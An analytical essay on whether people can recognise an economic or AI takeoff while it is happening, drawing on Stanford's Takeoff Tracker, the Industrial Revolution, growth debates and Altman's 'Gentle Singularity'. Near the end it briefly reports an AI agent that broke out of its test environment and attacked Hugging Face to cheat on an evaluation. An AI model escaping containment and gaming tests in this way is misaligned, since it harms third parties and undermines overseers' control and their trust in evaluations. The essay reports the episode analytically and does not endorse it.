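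Honest observers can disagree about whether AI has sped up progress because they compare it with different baselines. Suppose a laboratory's next advance takes twice as much research as the last, and AI lets the laboratory do twice as much research in the same time. Progress continues at the old speed, but without AI it would have been half as fast. Someone who compares this year with last year sees no acceleration, while someone who compares it with the same year without AI sees that progress is twice as fast.

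### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

Anyone can look at economic statistics, but people still have to decide which figures would show that a takeoff had begun. In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity", in which improvements in computing and AI make the economy grow ever faster. He concluded that it was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Takeoff Tracker* uses three of the six tests.

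| Nordhaus's test | Does the tracker use it? |
|---|---|
| Capital can readily replace labour | No, because timely estimates are hard to maintain and interpret |
| Productivity growth rises | Yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes |
| Capital grows faster than output | No, because the ratio could rise or fall |
| Computing's share of capital rises | Yes |
| More productivity growth goes unrecorded in official accounts | No, because regular estimates are hard to find |

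In the fourth test, the sign of takeoff can reverse as the takeoff proceeds. At first, firms may build a lot of computing equipment before automation raises output much, so capital grows faster than output. Later, each machine may produce more and more, so output grows faster than capital. An observer who knew only the early sign would mistake the later stage for the end of the takeoff.

The tracker has 12 indicators, including output growth, electricity generation and interest rates. Interest rates depend on what people expect as well as on what has happened, because people who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save. Two other indicators estimate the share of spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting every stage of the supply chain. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines could make the product, and the machines that make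 it, without any human labour.

For each indicator, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab fits a straight-line trend to the data from (usually) 1997 to 2019. It then holds the trend flat at its 2010 level and simulates thousands of ways ordinary variation could have moved the indicator around that level. The rating depends on where the indicator's average for the latest year falls among these simulations.

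| Rating | Position among the simulations | Indicators expected by chance | Indicators in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory evidence | 20th percentile or lower | 2.4 | 0 |
| Neutral evidence | Between the 20th and 80th | 7.2 | 7 |
| Mild evidence | From the 80th up to the 95th | 1.8 | 3 |
| Strong evidence | 95th percentile or higher | 0.6 | 2 |

The third column shows how many of the 12 indicators would get each rating on average if only ordinary variation had moved them from their 2010 levels. Five indicators showed mild or strong evidence, compared with an expected 2.4. But many of the indicators tend to move together, so even a fairly large excess could be due to chance. The Lab concluded that there was no decisive evidence of takeoff.

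The two indicators with strong evidence were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. The Lab says both were continuing their historical upward trends. They count as strong evidence because the baseline stays at its 2010 level, so an old trend will eventually cross the threshold just by continuing.

Two invented indicators show how much this matters. Both stood at 40 percent in 2010, and ordinary variation rarely raises either more than 3 points above its baseline.

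| | Level in 2026 | Rating with the baseline held at 40 | Rating with the old trend extended to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises half a point every year | 48 | Strong | Neutral (trend reaches 48) |
| Falls half a point a year until 2019, then recovers | 40 | Neutral | Strong (trend reaches 32) |

The Lab deliberately chose a flat baseline so that a falling indicator counts as evidence only once it returns to a higher level, while a rising trend counts as evidence if it simply continues. This baseline suits someone who wants to know how far the economy has moved towards one run by machines, but a baseline that extends the existing trend would be better for judging whether AI has recently changed the economy's direction.

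The result also depends on which indicators people watch. Output growth and both of the tracker's measures of productivity growth were neutral in June, so someone who watched only those would see an ordinary year and miss the strong evidence of a takeoff in capital's share of income. Even a rise in output growth could be hard to interpret, because building a data centre adds to GDP before the AI inside it has done any work. Fast growth can therefore reflect what people expect from AI as well as what AI produces.

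## What people could tell while the change was happening

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab can look for a takeoff in a dozen regularly updated statistics. People living through the Industrial Revolution had no official figures for national output, and Britain took its first census only in 1801. Historians disagree about how much people at the time noticed. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, describes the change as "curiously and instructively imperceptible to contemporaries". Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, calls the idea that contemporaries were unaware of it "simply and patently false".

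The disagreement is partly about what there was to notice. Many people in Britain could see that machines were transforming the cotton industry, but hardly anyone could tell that the growth would last.

### Why the economists expected growth to stop

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, the leading economists of the period, all thought growth had to end. Wrigley traces this view to the scarcity of land, which supplied wool, leather and timber as well as food and fuel. A growing economy had to use poorer land or work its existing land harder, and either way extra workers and capital would produce less and less. Smith thought that once a country had the "full complement of riches" its soil, climate and situation allowed, wages and profits would probably both be very low.

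In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), Ricardo gives the example of ten men on good land who grow 180 quarters of wheat a year (a quarter was eight bushels). As the population rises, farmers have to use worse land, where ten men grow less. The price of wheat rises enough that the smaller harvest still sells for £720, but wages have to rise too, because food costs more.

| Wheat grown by ten men on the poorest land in use | Price per quarter | Wages of the ten men | Left for the farmer |
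|---|---|---|---|
| 180 quarters | £4 | £240 | £480 |
| 150 quarters | £4.80 | £264 | £456 |
| 36 quarters | £20 | £720 | Nothing |

Ricardo expected investment to stop long before profits reached zero. He wrote that better machinery and discoveries in farming "happily checked" the fall in profits from time to time. In his example, an improvement that let ten men grow 180 quarters instead of 150 on the same land would bring profits back to £480. His forecast therefore assumed that such improvements wouldn't keep up with the need for more food. Earlier periods of growth had ended in stagnation, which gave him some reason to think so.

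Wrigley attributes the continued growth to coal, which let people use energy that plants had stored over geological time instead of only the recent growth they could burn as wood. Wrigley's shorter account for VoxEU gives energy use in England and Wales by source, so readers can calculate coal's share.

| Decade | Share of energy from coal |
|---|---|
| 1561–70 | 11% |
| 1700–09 | 50% |
| 1750–59 | 61% |
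| 1800–09 | 79% |
| 1850–59 | 92% |

Coal was therefore already the main source of energy when Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. But scholars have put these figures together only recently, and Smith would have seen no sudden change even in a complete set, because coal use per person roughly doubled every half-century throughout the three centuries. Coal also supplied only heat until engineers developed an effective steam engine, so mechanical work still depended mostly on muscles, and therefore on food and fodder from the land.

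Some of Smith's successors did consider whether progress might accelerate. Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), reports that many able men thought they were "touching on a period big with the most important changes". People were asking whether humanity would advance "with accelerated velocity" towards unlimited improvement or swing forever between happiness and misery. Malthus lists scientific discoveries, the spread of knowledge through printing, new political ideas and the French Revolution as reasons for the optimism, but not factories or steam engines.

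Malthus rejected the optimistic view because unchecked population grows by a constant ratio, while the food supply grows only by a constant amount. He also thought forecasters should point to a change already under way. Anyone who predicts that people will turn into ostriches, he wrote, should first show that human necks are getting longer. This rule guards well against fantasy, but a forecaster who follows it will miss any change whose early signs nobody has measured.

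### What people did notice

In 1789, the journalist William Combe wrote that Richard Arkwright's spinning machine, which could spin more than 4,000 threads at once from one water wheel, had "portended a considerable revolution in the manufactures of Great Britain". In 1812, the poet Robert Southey wrote of a "tremendous change" over the previous forty years, which he thought had made life much worse for the poorest and most numerous class. Two years later, the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun found the progress of manufactures over the previous thirty years so rapid that it "exceeds all credibility". That period began in 1784, within a year of the date Rostow later chose for the British take-off.

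Hardy (2016), in *The Origins of the Idea of the Industrial Revolution*, explains that such writers looked mainly at cotton. They could see the new machines, and they had figures showing steep rises in imports of raw cotton and exports of cotton goods. They paid less attention to craft industries and to the earlier movement of workers into manufacturing and trade. They may therefore have seen a more sudden change than the whole economy went through, much as later historians did when they gave cotton and iron too much weight.

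What people noticed also depended on where they lived. Mokyr points out that the early factories were concentrated in a few districts, which helps explain why novelists rarely mentioned them. Jane Austen, for instance, lived mostly in the south of England, far from the Lancashire cotton mills.

Even people who saw the mills couldn't tell how long the growth would continue. Britain was at war with France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, and many people suspected that its manufacturing success was an artificial result of the war. The slump that followed the peace seemed to confirm this. According to Hardy, people could see the previous fifty years of industrial progress as a lasting transformation only when the economy recovered in the early 1820s.

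In 1822, the British prime minister, Lord Liverpool, told Parliament that anyone who had left the country before 1792 and now returned would find "the whole face of the country entirely altered". By modern estimates, British output had grown by about 60 percent in those thirty years. The returning traveller would have seen all of that growth at once, while someone who had stayed would have seen about 1.6 percent a year.

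The historian Thomas Babington Macaulay made one of the more successful forecasts in 1830, in a reply to Southey's gloomy view of the future. He imagined that by 1930 Britain and Ireland would have 50 million people, better fed and housed than in his own day, and that every house would have machines that worked on principles not yet discovered. He added that many people would think this insane. The population around 1930 was about 49 million. He was wrong, though, that railways would replace all the highways and that everyone would travel by steam.

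Macaulay thought England had been getting richer for centuries despite wars, debts and bad government, and that in every generation people had wrongly believed progress was about to end. His argument didn't depend on a recent acceleration, so a reader who accepted it could have expected great wealth by 1930 without noticing that an industrial revolution was under way.

By the 1830s, machinery had several well-known enthusiasts. *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution* (Coleman, 1989) names the mathematician Charles Babbage among them, along with Edward Baines, who compared the effect of the textile inventions on manufacturing to that of printing on literature.

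John Stuart Mill wrote in *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, that knowledge of nature was advancing faster than in any previous age, and that people were also turning it into practical power more quickly. His example was the electric telegraph, which appeared only a few years after the theory behind it. Mill was enthusiastic about the progress of knowledge, but not about what it had done for workers.

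In the chapter of *The Principles of Political Economy* on an economy that has stopped growing, Mill called it "questionable" whether all the inventions so far had "lightened the day's toil of any human being". He thought they had made fortunes for manufacturers and comforts for the middle classes, but had mostly let a larger population live the same life of drudgery. Machines had not yet begun to bring the great changes he thought they could. The remark still appears in an edition that mentions the American Civil War, so he hadn't changed his mind by the 1860s.

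Mill may have been aware of the Industrial Revolution when he expressed this doubt. The economic historian Robert Allen has found that output per worker rose during its early decades while real wages stagnated, and that wages kept pace with productivity only after the mid-nineteenth century. In 1848, an observer could reasonably have thought the change had hardly started if they measured it by workers' lives, though they would have thought it far advanced if they measured it by knowledge or output.

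### A name that came late

People were calling changes in industry a "revolution" well before they had a name for the whole event. Katigbak's *Snatched the lightning from the sky and the scepter from tyrants* quotes the agricultural writer Arthur Young, who wrote of wool manufacturing in 1788 that "a revolution is in the making". The phrase "industrial revolution" appeared in France in the 1820s, including in an 1827 newspaper headline. Coleman explains that people at first usually used it to compare new machines to France's political revolutions, and that it might refer only to one town's textile industry.

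The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui applied the term "industrial revolution" to England in 1837, and the Belgian writer Natalis Briavoinne used it as a chapter title in 1839. Friedrich Engels made it central to his account of the English working class, published in German in 1845. The term was still very rare in English. In 1848, Mill wrote that the opening of foreign trade sometimes brings about "a complete industrial revolution" in a country, but he later weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". The term became popular in Britain only after lectures by the historian Arnold Toynbee were published in 1884, a year after his death.

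Coleman suggests two reasons why the name "industrial revolution" arrived late. "Revolution" reminded English readers of the violence in France, and "industry" still usually meant hard work instead of manufacturing. Neither reason has much to do with whether people had noticed the machines, so the late name is poor evidence that they hadn't. Mokyr makes a similar point by asking how many people in the Roman Empire said they were living in "classical antiquity".

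### An observer in 1700

Kokotajlo and Christiano have debated when someone with good growth figures could first have seen the acceleration coming. To support the idea that a point of no return can come before growth speeds up, Kokotajlo argued that European powers already controlled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Christiano replied that growth in Europe was already extraordinary by then.

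Kokotajlo relied on estimates of world output, mostly 50 or 100 years apart. They show growth of 0.40 percent a year from 1650 to 1700. The only earlier period with faster growth was 1300 to 1350, at 0.47 percent, which he dismissed as a recovery from earlier disasters. Growth in other periods had often been between 0.1 and 0.3 percent, so he thought 1700 was the first time an observer would suspect that a new growth mode was beginning. He admitted that the data might be bad. The rise before 1350 is suspicious, since the Black Death reached Europe in 1347.

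Christiano looked at population over longer periods. The population of the UK grew by about 0.14 percent a year from 1000 to 1500, enough to double it over those 500 years. If the world's population had grown that fast from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual (very rough) estimates are closer to 50-fold. By that standard, British population growth was already fast before 1500, and the growth rate then nearly tripled.

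| Period | UK population, growth per year | World population, growth per year | World output, growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.18% | 0.27% |

The population figures are Christiano's, and the last column averages Kokotajlo's own figures over the same periods. These averages also accelerate well before the Industrial Revolution, so much of the disagreement comes from the length of the periods they compared. A plague or a recovery can hide the trend over half a century, but these mostly cancel out over five centuries, which is why Christiano wanted a period long enough to include both. The disadvantage of a long average is that observers have to wait for it, since nobody could have calculated average growth from 1500 to 1700 until 1700.

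Christiano then applied the story to modern growth rates. In his version, US output doubles in 15 years, which is about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in seven. An observer like Kokotajlo's wouldn't say until the end of the seven-year doubling that a new growth mode might be starting, although things had become clearly crazy during it. Christiano wouldn't find this scenario surprising, and he said that if Kokotajlo considered it typical, they might not really disagree.

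Kokotajlo suggested that a pandemic or an economic crisis might come before the fast growth. Respectable economists could then explain the growth as catching up, plus some noise, until about the fifth year of the seven-year doubling.

Recovery from a crisis is unlikely to explain five years of growth fast enough to double output in seven. That pace is about 10.4 percent a year. If a crisis had left output 10 percent below a trend of 3 percent growth, the economy would be back on trend in about 18 months, and any further fast growth would need another explanation. Recovery could account for all five years only if output had started nearly 30 percent below trend.

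By the end of the exchange, Kokotajlo still found a gap between the point of no return and faster growth plausible, but he thought the Industrial Revolution supported the idea less than he had believed. The observer in this debate also has far more information than anyone had in 1700. Both sets of figures are modern reconstructions, and people at the time could not have looked up world output or population for the previous thousand years.

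### Computers in 1964 and 1987

Once people knew about one industrial revolution, they began to expect others. Coleman notes that by the 1950s engineers and science writers were saying that factory automation had started, or was about to start, a "second industrial revolution."

In March 1964, a committee of academics, writers and activists sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". Its three revolutions were in automation, weapons and human rights. The committee argued that computers and automatic machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, and that the government should therefore guarantee everyone an income. But mass unemployment wasn't as close as the committee feared. US unemployment fell from an average of 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969. Tax cuts and Vietnam War spending helped create jobs, so the fall doesn't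 prove that machines were replacing few workers.

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." That was true of the statistics at the time, but anyone who took it as a forecast that computers would never raise productivity would have been wrong within ten years. Growth in US labour productivity roughly doubled in the mid-1990s and stayed high for about a decade before slowing again.

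*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports that computing raised productivity faster and by more than steam had at a similar stage. Steam's economic effect was tiny in 1800, but someone who dismissed the technology for that reason would have been wrong.

The 1964 committee made the reverse mistake. It looked at what machines could do and expected the economic impact to follow quickly. To interpret either kind of evidence, observers needed to estimate how long a new capability takes to affect the economy, and they had little experience with computers to base an estimate on.

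### What these cases can show about AI

Kishtainy wrote in December 2025 that AI had so far contributed only modestly to productivity, and that people were already calling this a "productivity paradox". Pointing to experts who failed to foresee the Industrial Revolution is a weak reply, because the people who get quoted are not a fair sample of those who made forecasts.

| | A large change followed | No large change followed |
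|---|---|---|
| **Expected a large change** | Macaulay, 1830 | The "Triple Revolution" committee on automation, 1964 |
| **Expected growth to stop or little to change** | Malthus, 1798; Ricardo, 1817 | People who correctly ignored a fashionable invention |

The bottom right cell has no famous names, because few people remember a correct prediction that nothing much would happen. It could still contain the most cases of the four. Suppose people predict 100 technological revolutions, ten of which happen, and experts dismiss 80 of the predictions, including eight of the ten that come true. A collection of famous mistakes would include those eight but not the 72 predictions the experts were right to dismiss, so it would make the experts look hopeless. Ten percent of the predictions they dismissed came true, the same proportion as among all 100, so knowing that experts had dismissed a prediction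 would not help us judge whether it would come true.

A clearer difference between the two periods is that Ricardo had no national accounts, whereas governments now publish output figures every quarter. An acceleration like the one in Christiano's scaled-down version would probably show up in them soon. Suppose growth normally averages 3 percent a year and a typical year differs from that by 1.5 percentage points. Growth of 10.4 percent would stand out from ordinary variation (by at least two standard errors) in its first year. Growth of 4.7 percent, enough to double output in 15 years, would take about three years to stand out.

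Even with better statistics, people in 1815 couldn't have told whether growth would last. A modern observer could see output rise by 10 percent in a year and still not know whether it came from a recovery, a temporary investment boom or the start of a takeoff.

Today's observers also know that growth can speed up enormously and stay fast, which Smith and Malthus had never seen. This makes it easier to take another speedup seriously, but it can also cause false alarms, as with the talk of a second industrial revolution in the 1950s.

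Some economists expect AI to have a limited effect because some tasks will still need people. Ricardo reasoned similarly about land, which he expected to limit growth. His mistake shows that an input can stop being the main limit on growth, but it doesn't show that this will happen to human labour.

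## Why change looks steep ahead and flat behind

Many people lived through the early Industrial Revolution without seeing much of it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, thinks an AI takeoff could also feel fairly ordinary to the people living through it. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". He asks readers to compare how wild the idea of having something close to AGI by 2025 would have sounded in 2020 with what those five years were actually like.

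The essay doesn't set this out as a formal argument, but it has roughly these steps:

1. Technological progress is one smooth exponential curve.
2. Such a curve looks the same from every date, steep ahead and flat behind.
3. Earlier stretches also looked steep in advance, and people coped with them.
4. So the next stretch will probably feel "impressive but manageable" too.

Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the essay's title as a sign that Altman belongs in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp. But Altman's argument is about how a takeoff would feel, not how long it would last, and his essay also imagines AI doing a decade's worth of research in a month.

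### Why an exponential has no knee

The second step is correct for exponential growth. If a quantity doubles every *T* years, then moving *s* years along the curve gives

2^((*t* + *s*)/*T*) = 2^(*s*/*T*) · 2^(*t*/*T*)

The shift multiplies every value by the same number, 2^(*s*/*T*), so an observer who sets today's level to 1 draws the same graph at any date. With a doubling time of one year, the quantity will gain 31 times its present level over the next five years, but it gained 31/32 of that level over the last five. The first gain is 32 times the second, whatever date the observer starts from.

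Graphs of exponential growth still seem to have a "knee", where a nearly flat line turns sharply upwards. One way to locate it is to find where the line on the page reaches 45 degrees. The table shows where this happens for a quantity that starts at 1 in year 0 and doubles every ten years, drawn on a square graph just tall enough to fit the line.

| Last year on the graph | Year of the apparent knee | Height of the knee on the graph |
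|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 29% |
| 100 | 72 | 14% |
| 200 | 162 | 7% |

If a quantity doubles every ten years, someone who graphs it in year 100 will say that growth took off around year 72. Someone who graphs it in year 200 will put the takeoff around year 162, and on that graph the first century stays within the bottom thousandth of the graph's height. The two dates differ because the graphs were drawn at different times, not because the growth rate changed.

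The knee disappears on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth is a straight line. If the doubling time had fallen, say from ten years to two, the line would bend on that scale too. We can therefore check a claim that AI has reached the knee of the curve by plotting the data on a logarithmic scale and looking for a bend.

### Where Altman and Musk put the present

It is hard to tell how far along a curve you are when it has no landmarks, and the leaders of AI companies gave very different answers in 2026. In July, Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In December, he said that we are "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). Taken literally, the two statements mean that the singularity moved further away during five months in which AI improved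 a great deal.

Elon Musk's statements are also hard to put in order. In January, he said that we had entered the singularity (LaPresse, 2026), and in February he called a social network for AI agents its beginning (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). By late November, he said in a post that "unequivocal" superintelligence had arrived (reproduced in Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). He also predicted AGI by 2025 and, when that year passed, changed the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

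Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, as saying we are in the "foothills" of the singularity. This description is at least compatible with most of the other answers.

The psychologist Gary Marcus complains that none of these people has defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he goes through several possible meanings, including growth beyond human control, a merger of people with machines, and a machine that far surpasses anyone at everything. He concludes that none of them has happened and doesn't expect superintelligence this decade. He also doubts that our descendants will pick out a single moment as the singularity, and agrees in this with Altman, who thinks it happens "bit by bit".

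Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's version with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break. In Altman's version, the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, so each new ability can count as another sign that it has arrived. The claim is therefore very hard to refute, and it doesn't help estimate how much of the takeoff remains.

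### A hyperbola also looks the same from every date

The main problem with Altman's argument is that he infers that the future will be manageable from the fact that the growth curve looks the same from every point on it. Hyperbolic growth also looks the same from every point, yet it reaches infinity in a finite time.

On the hyperbola used earlier, *Y* = *C*/(*D* − *t*), each doubling uses up half of the time left. If *R* years are left, the next doubling takes *R*/2 years, so the end is always two current doubling times away. If *u* is time from now, measured in units of the next doubling's length, then

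future level / present level = 2 / (2 − *u*)

*R* has dropped out of the formula, so observers who measure time by the current pace of change all draw the same graph, whatever the date. The quantity will gain as much as its present level over the next unit of time, but it gained only a third of that over the last unit. The graph therefore looks steep ahead and flatter behind, as Altman describes.

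| Years left | Length of the next doubling | Time left, in current doubling times | Growth over the next calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 years | 2 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5 years | 2 | 11% |
| 4 | 2 years | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 | 100% |

The first row is close to today's world economy. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law could pass 13, one after another, in the time left, but in the last row it couldn't finish one. Legislatures in both situations see the same curve ahead if they measure time by the current pace, so they can't tell from its shape whether the takeoff will be gentle.

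Each doubling takes the same amount of time on an exponential, but half as long as the one before on this hyperbola. People with a dated record of past doublings could therefore tell the two curves apart if the data were good enough, but the data for most of economic history aren't.

Even a true exponential needn't be gentle. If the water in a room starts one centimetre deep and doubles in depth every hour, it is 128 centimetres deep after seven hours, and most adults can still stand in it. An hour later it is 256 centimetres deep and over their heads. The depth doubled in that hour as it did in every other, so the curve has no special point, but this doubling matters more to the people in the room because their height is fixed.

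Altman's essay also gives reasons to doubt the first step of its argument. It describes several feedback loops that don't all produce the same kind of growth. Robots that build robots could grow exponentially, like the automated factories in the earlier example, though perhaps with a much shorter doubling time than today's economy. AI could also speed up AI research. Doing a decade of research in a year is ten times the old pace, and doing it in a month is 120 times. If each improvement in AI keeps raising the pace like this, growth is faster than exponential.

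The essay ends with the hope that we will scale "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully" through superintelligence. Growth can have some of these properties without the others. A hyperbola is smooth until its final date but isn't exponential. The water in the room rises smoothly and exponentially, but the rise isn't uneventful, because people eventually drown.

### The moving standard

Past change looks flat partly because of how people judge achievements. AI researchers have long complained of an "AI effect", in which people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, with chess as the usual example. Altman describes the same habit when he writes that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum people expect. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel.

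Altman gave a more recent example in the December interview, translated into Chinese in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). He said that some people already find the year's advances in mathematics unsurprising, but that it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had expected them in January. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, likewise thinks that most people have quietly adapted to AI abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years ago, according to the summary of a conversation between Achiam and Jaffee (2026). These are the impressions of two people at one company, so they are weak evidence about the general public.

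If people's standards rise as AI improves, they can miss its progress completely. Suppose people are impressed only by an AI eight times as good as the one they have, on some agreed scale. If AI doubles in ability every year, an eightfold improvement takes three years. Impressive AI will therefore always be three years away, even though AI becomes about a thousand times better each decade. Someone who notices only that impressive AI never arrives could sincerely report that not much is happening.

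On the hyperbola, the wait under the same standard gets shorter over time, because three doublings always use up seven-eighths of the time left. Impressive AI is 35 years away when 40 years remain, but only 21 months away when two years remain. A forecast that stays at "three years from now" is therefore consistent with exponential progress and a moving standard, while a forecast that keeps getting shorter suggests that something has sped up.

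One remedy is to write the standard down beforehand. Eighteen months before his essay, Marcus made a bet that listed ten things an AI as good as the best people should be able to do. By his own count, AI could do no more than two of them by the summer of 2026. That count is some months old, but the list stays the same, so anyone can count again and see how much has changed.

### Horizons that recede and horizons that don't

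Vernor Vinge thought of the singularity as a kind of horizon beyond which people can't predict what will happen, because minds greater than ours are shaping events. If it works like the horizon at sea, it recedes as the observer advances, so nobody ever reaches it.

The distance to such a horizon depends on the curve. Suppose people can see roughly one doubling ahead. On an exponential, that is always the same number of years. On the hyperbola, they can see 20 years ahead when 40 remain, but only one year ahead when two remain. The horizon still recedes, but people get less and less notice of what is coming.

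Altman's own remarks hint that he can see less far ahead than he used to. In June 2025 he found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, about ten years ahead. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December 2026 he said he couldn't make a confident prediction about 2029, little more than two years away. These were casual remarks about somewhat different questions, so they aren't measurements. Still, a closer horizon is what we would expect if progress were speeding up, and it fits badly with the idea that the view is always the same.

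The horizon beyond which people can't predict recedes over time only because they can come to understand new developments by living through them. Someone in 1900 who couldn't picture the aircraft of 1950 could understand them by living until 1950. But Vinge expected prediction to fail because people would be dealing with greater minds, and waiting doesn't make a greater mind easier to predict. The horizon might therefore stop receding for people whose own minds stay as they are.

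A proposal Altman made in December would prevent this. He wants to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future", as Sanders quotes him. The limit needn't be permanent, because he expects people to become smarter too, through better explanations from machines or through advances in biology and brain interfaces.

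Altman and Musk prefer a different image, the event horizon of a black hole. Nothing can come back across this boundary, and it doesn't recede. Altman writes in his essay that we are already past it, and also that the world is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". These claims are compatible in physics, because a person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon. Musk calls the singularity a point of no return, according to LaPresse. If it is one, the fact that life still feels normal is no reason to think that people could still turn back.

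### Mowshowitz's criticism

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. If the takeoff has started, he writes, the present quiet is the "calm before the storm", or perhaps just "how exponentials work". He thinks the world would become strange when superintelligence is built, not when it is close to being built, so the fact that the singularity hasn't hit hard yet doesn't show whether it will.

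The two quoted phrases are different claims. Pure exponential growth has no storm, because each period brings the same proportional change as the last. A storm needs either faster-than-exponential growth or a fixed threshold, like the height of the people in the flooded room.

Mowshowitz has such a threshold in mind, the point where AI becomes more capable than people at nearly everything. Altman writes that people can adapt to almost anything. Mowshowitz replies that some changes are like decapitation, and that nobody can adapt to competing with something sufficiently more capable. In chess, people and computers working together could for a while beat computers alone, but eventually even a player who had adapted well to every earlier stage would have had nothing to add.

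Mowshowitz also thinks Altman sets a very low bar for normal life. Altman writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes, which Mowshowitz points out people also did in 1000 BC.

He also doesn't accept that people have got used to AI. He thinks they mostly ignore it because they are busy and haven't found out what it can do. He says he hasn't had time to explore it properly himself. If he is right, past change looks flat partly because nobody has used some of AI's abilities yet, and their effects could still arrive, possibly quite quickly.

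The best reply to Mowshowitz relies on how slowly society changes, not on the shape of the curve. In an August interview covered in 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈：AI瓶颈正从模型智能转向人类行为惯性* (2026), Altman admitted that when GPT-4 came out in 2023, he expected it to upend the software industry quickly. He said he had underestimated the inertia of the economy and of people, including himself. Even though he has Codex, he still opens his emails, copies and pastes, and keeps a to-do list much as he did twenty years ago. Axios also notes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life.

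This makes the calm somewhat informative after all. Altman's essay said that 2026 would probably bring systems that could find novel insights, and it did. Anyone who expected such systems to radically change daily life at once has some reason to reconsider. If one theory implied an 80 percent chance of calm and another implied 40 percent, observing calm should double the odds of the first relative to the second. But Mowshowitz's theory also predicted calm at this stage. If it implied the same 80 percent chance as Altman's, the calm doesn't change the odds between them.

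Inertia also slows AI only when it has to wait for people to adopt it. In July, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. It could do this without any company redesigning its work first. OpenAI was still able to shut the models down, as the analyst Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez, so the episode fell well short of what Mowshowitz fears.

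By December, Altman was no longer counting on the takeoff to be gentle on its own. He said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself, would go well for people, and that "we are going to need limits about how fast and how far" it may go. He also said that the strangest change in his life during this period so far was in how time felt.
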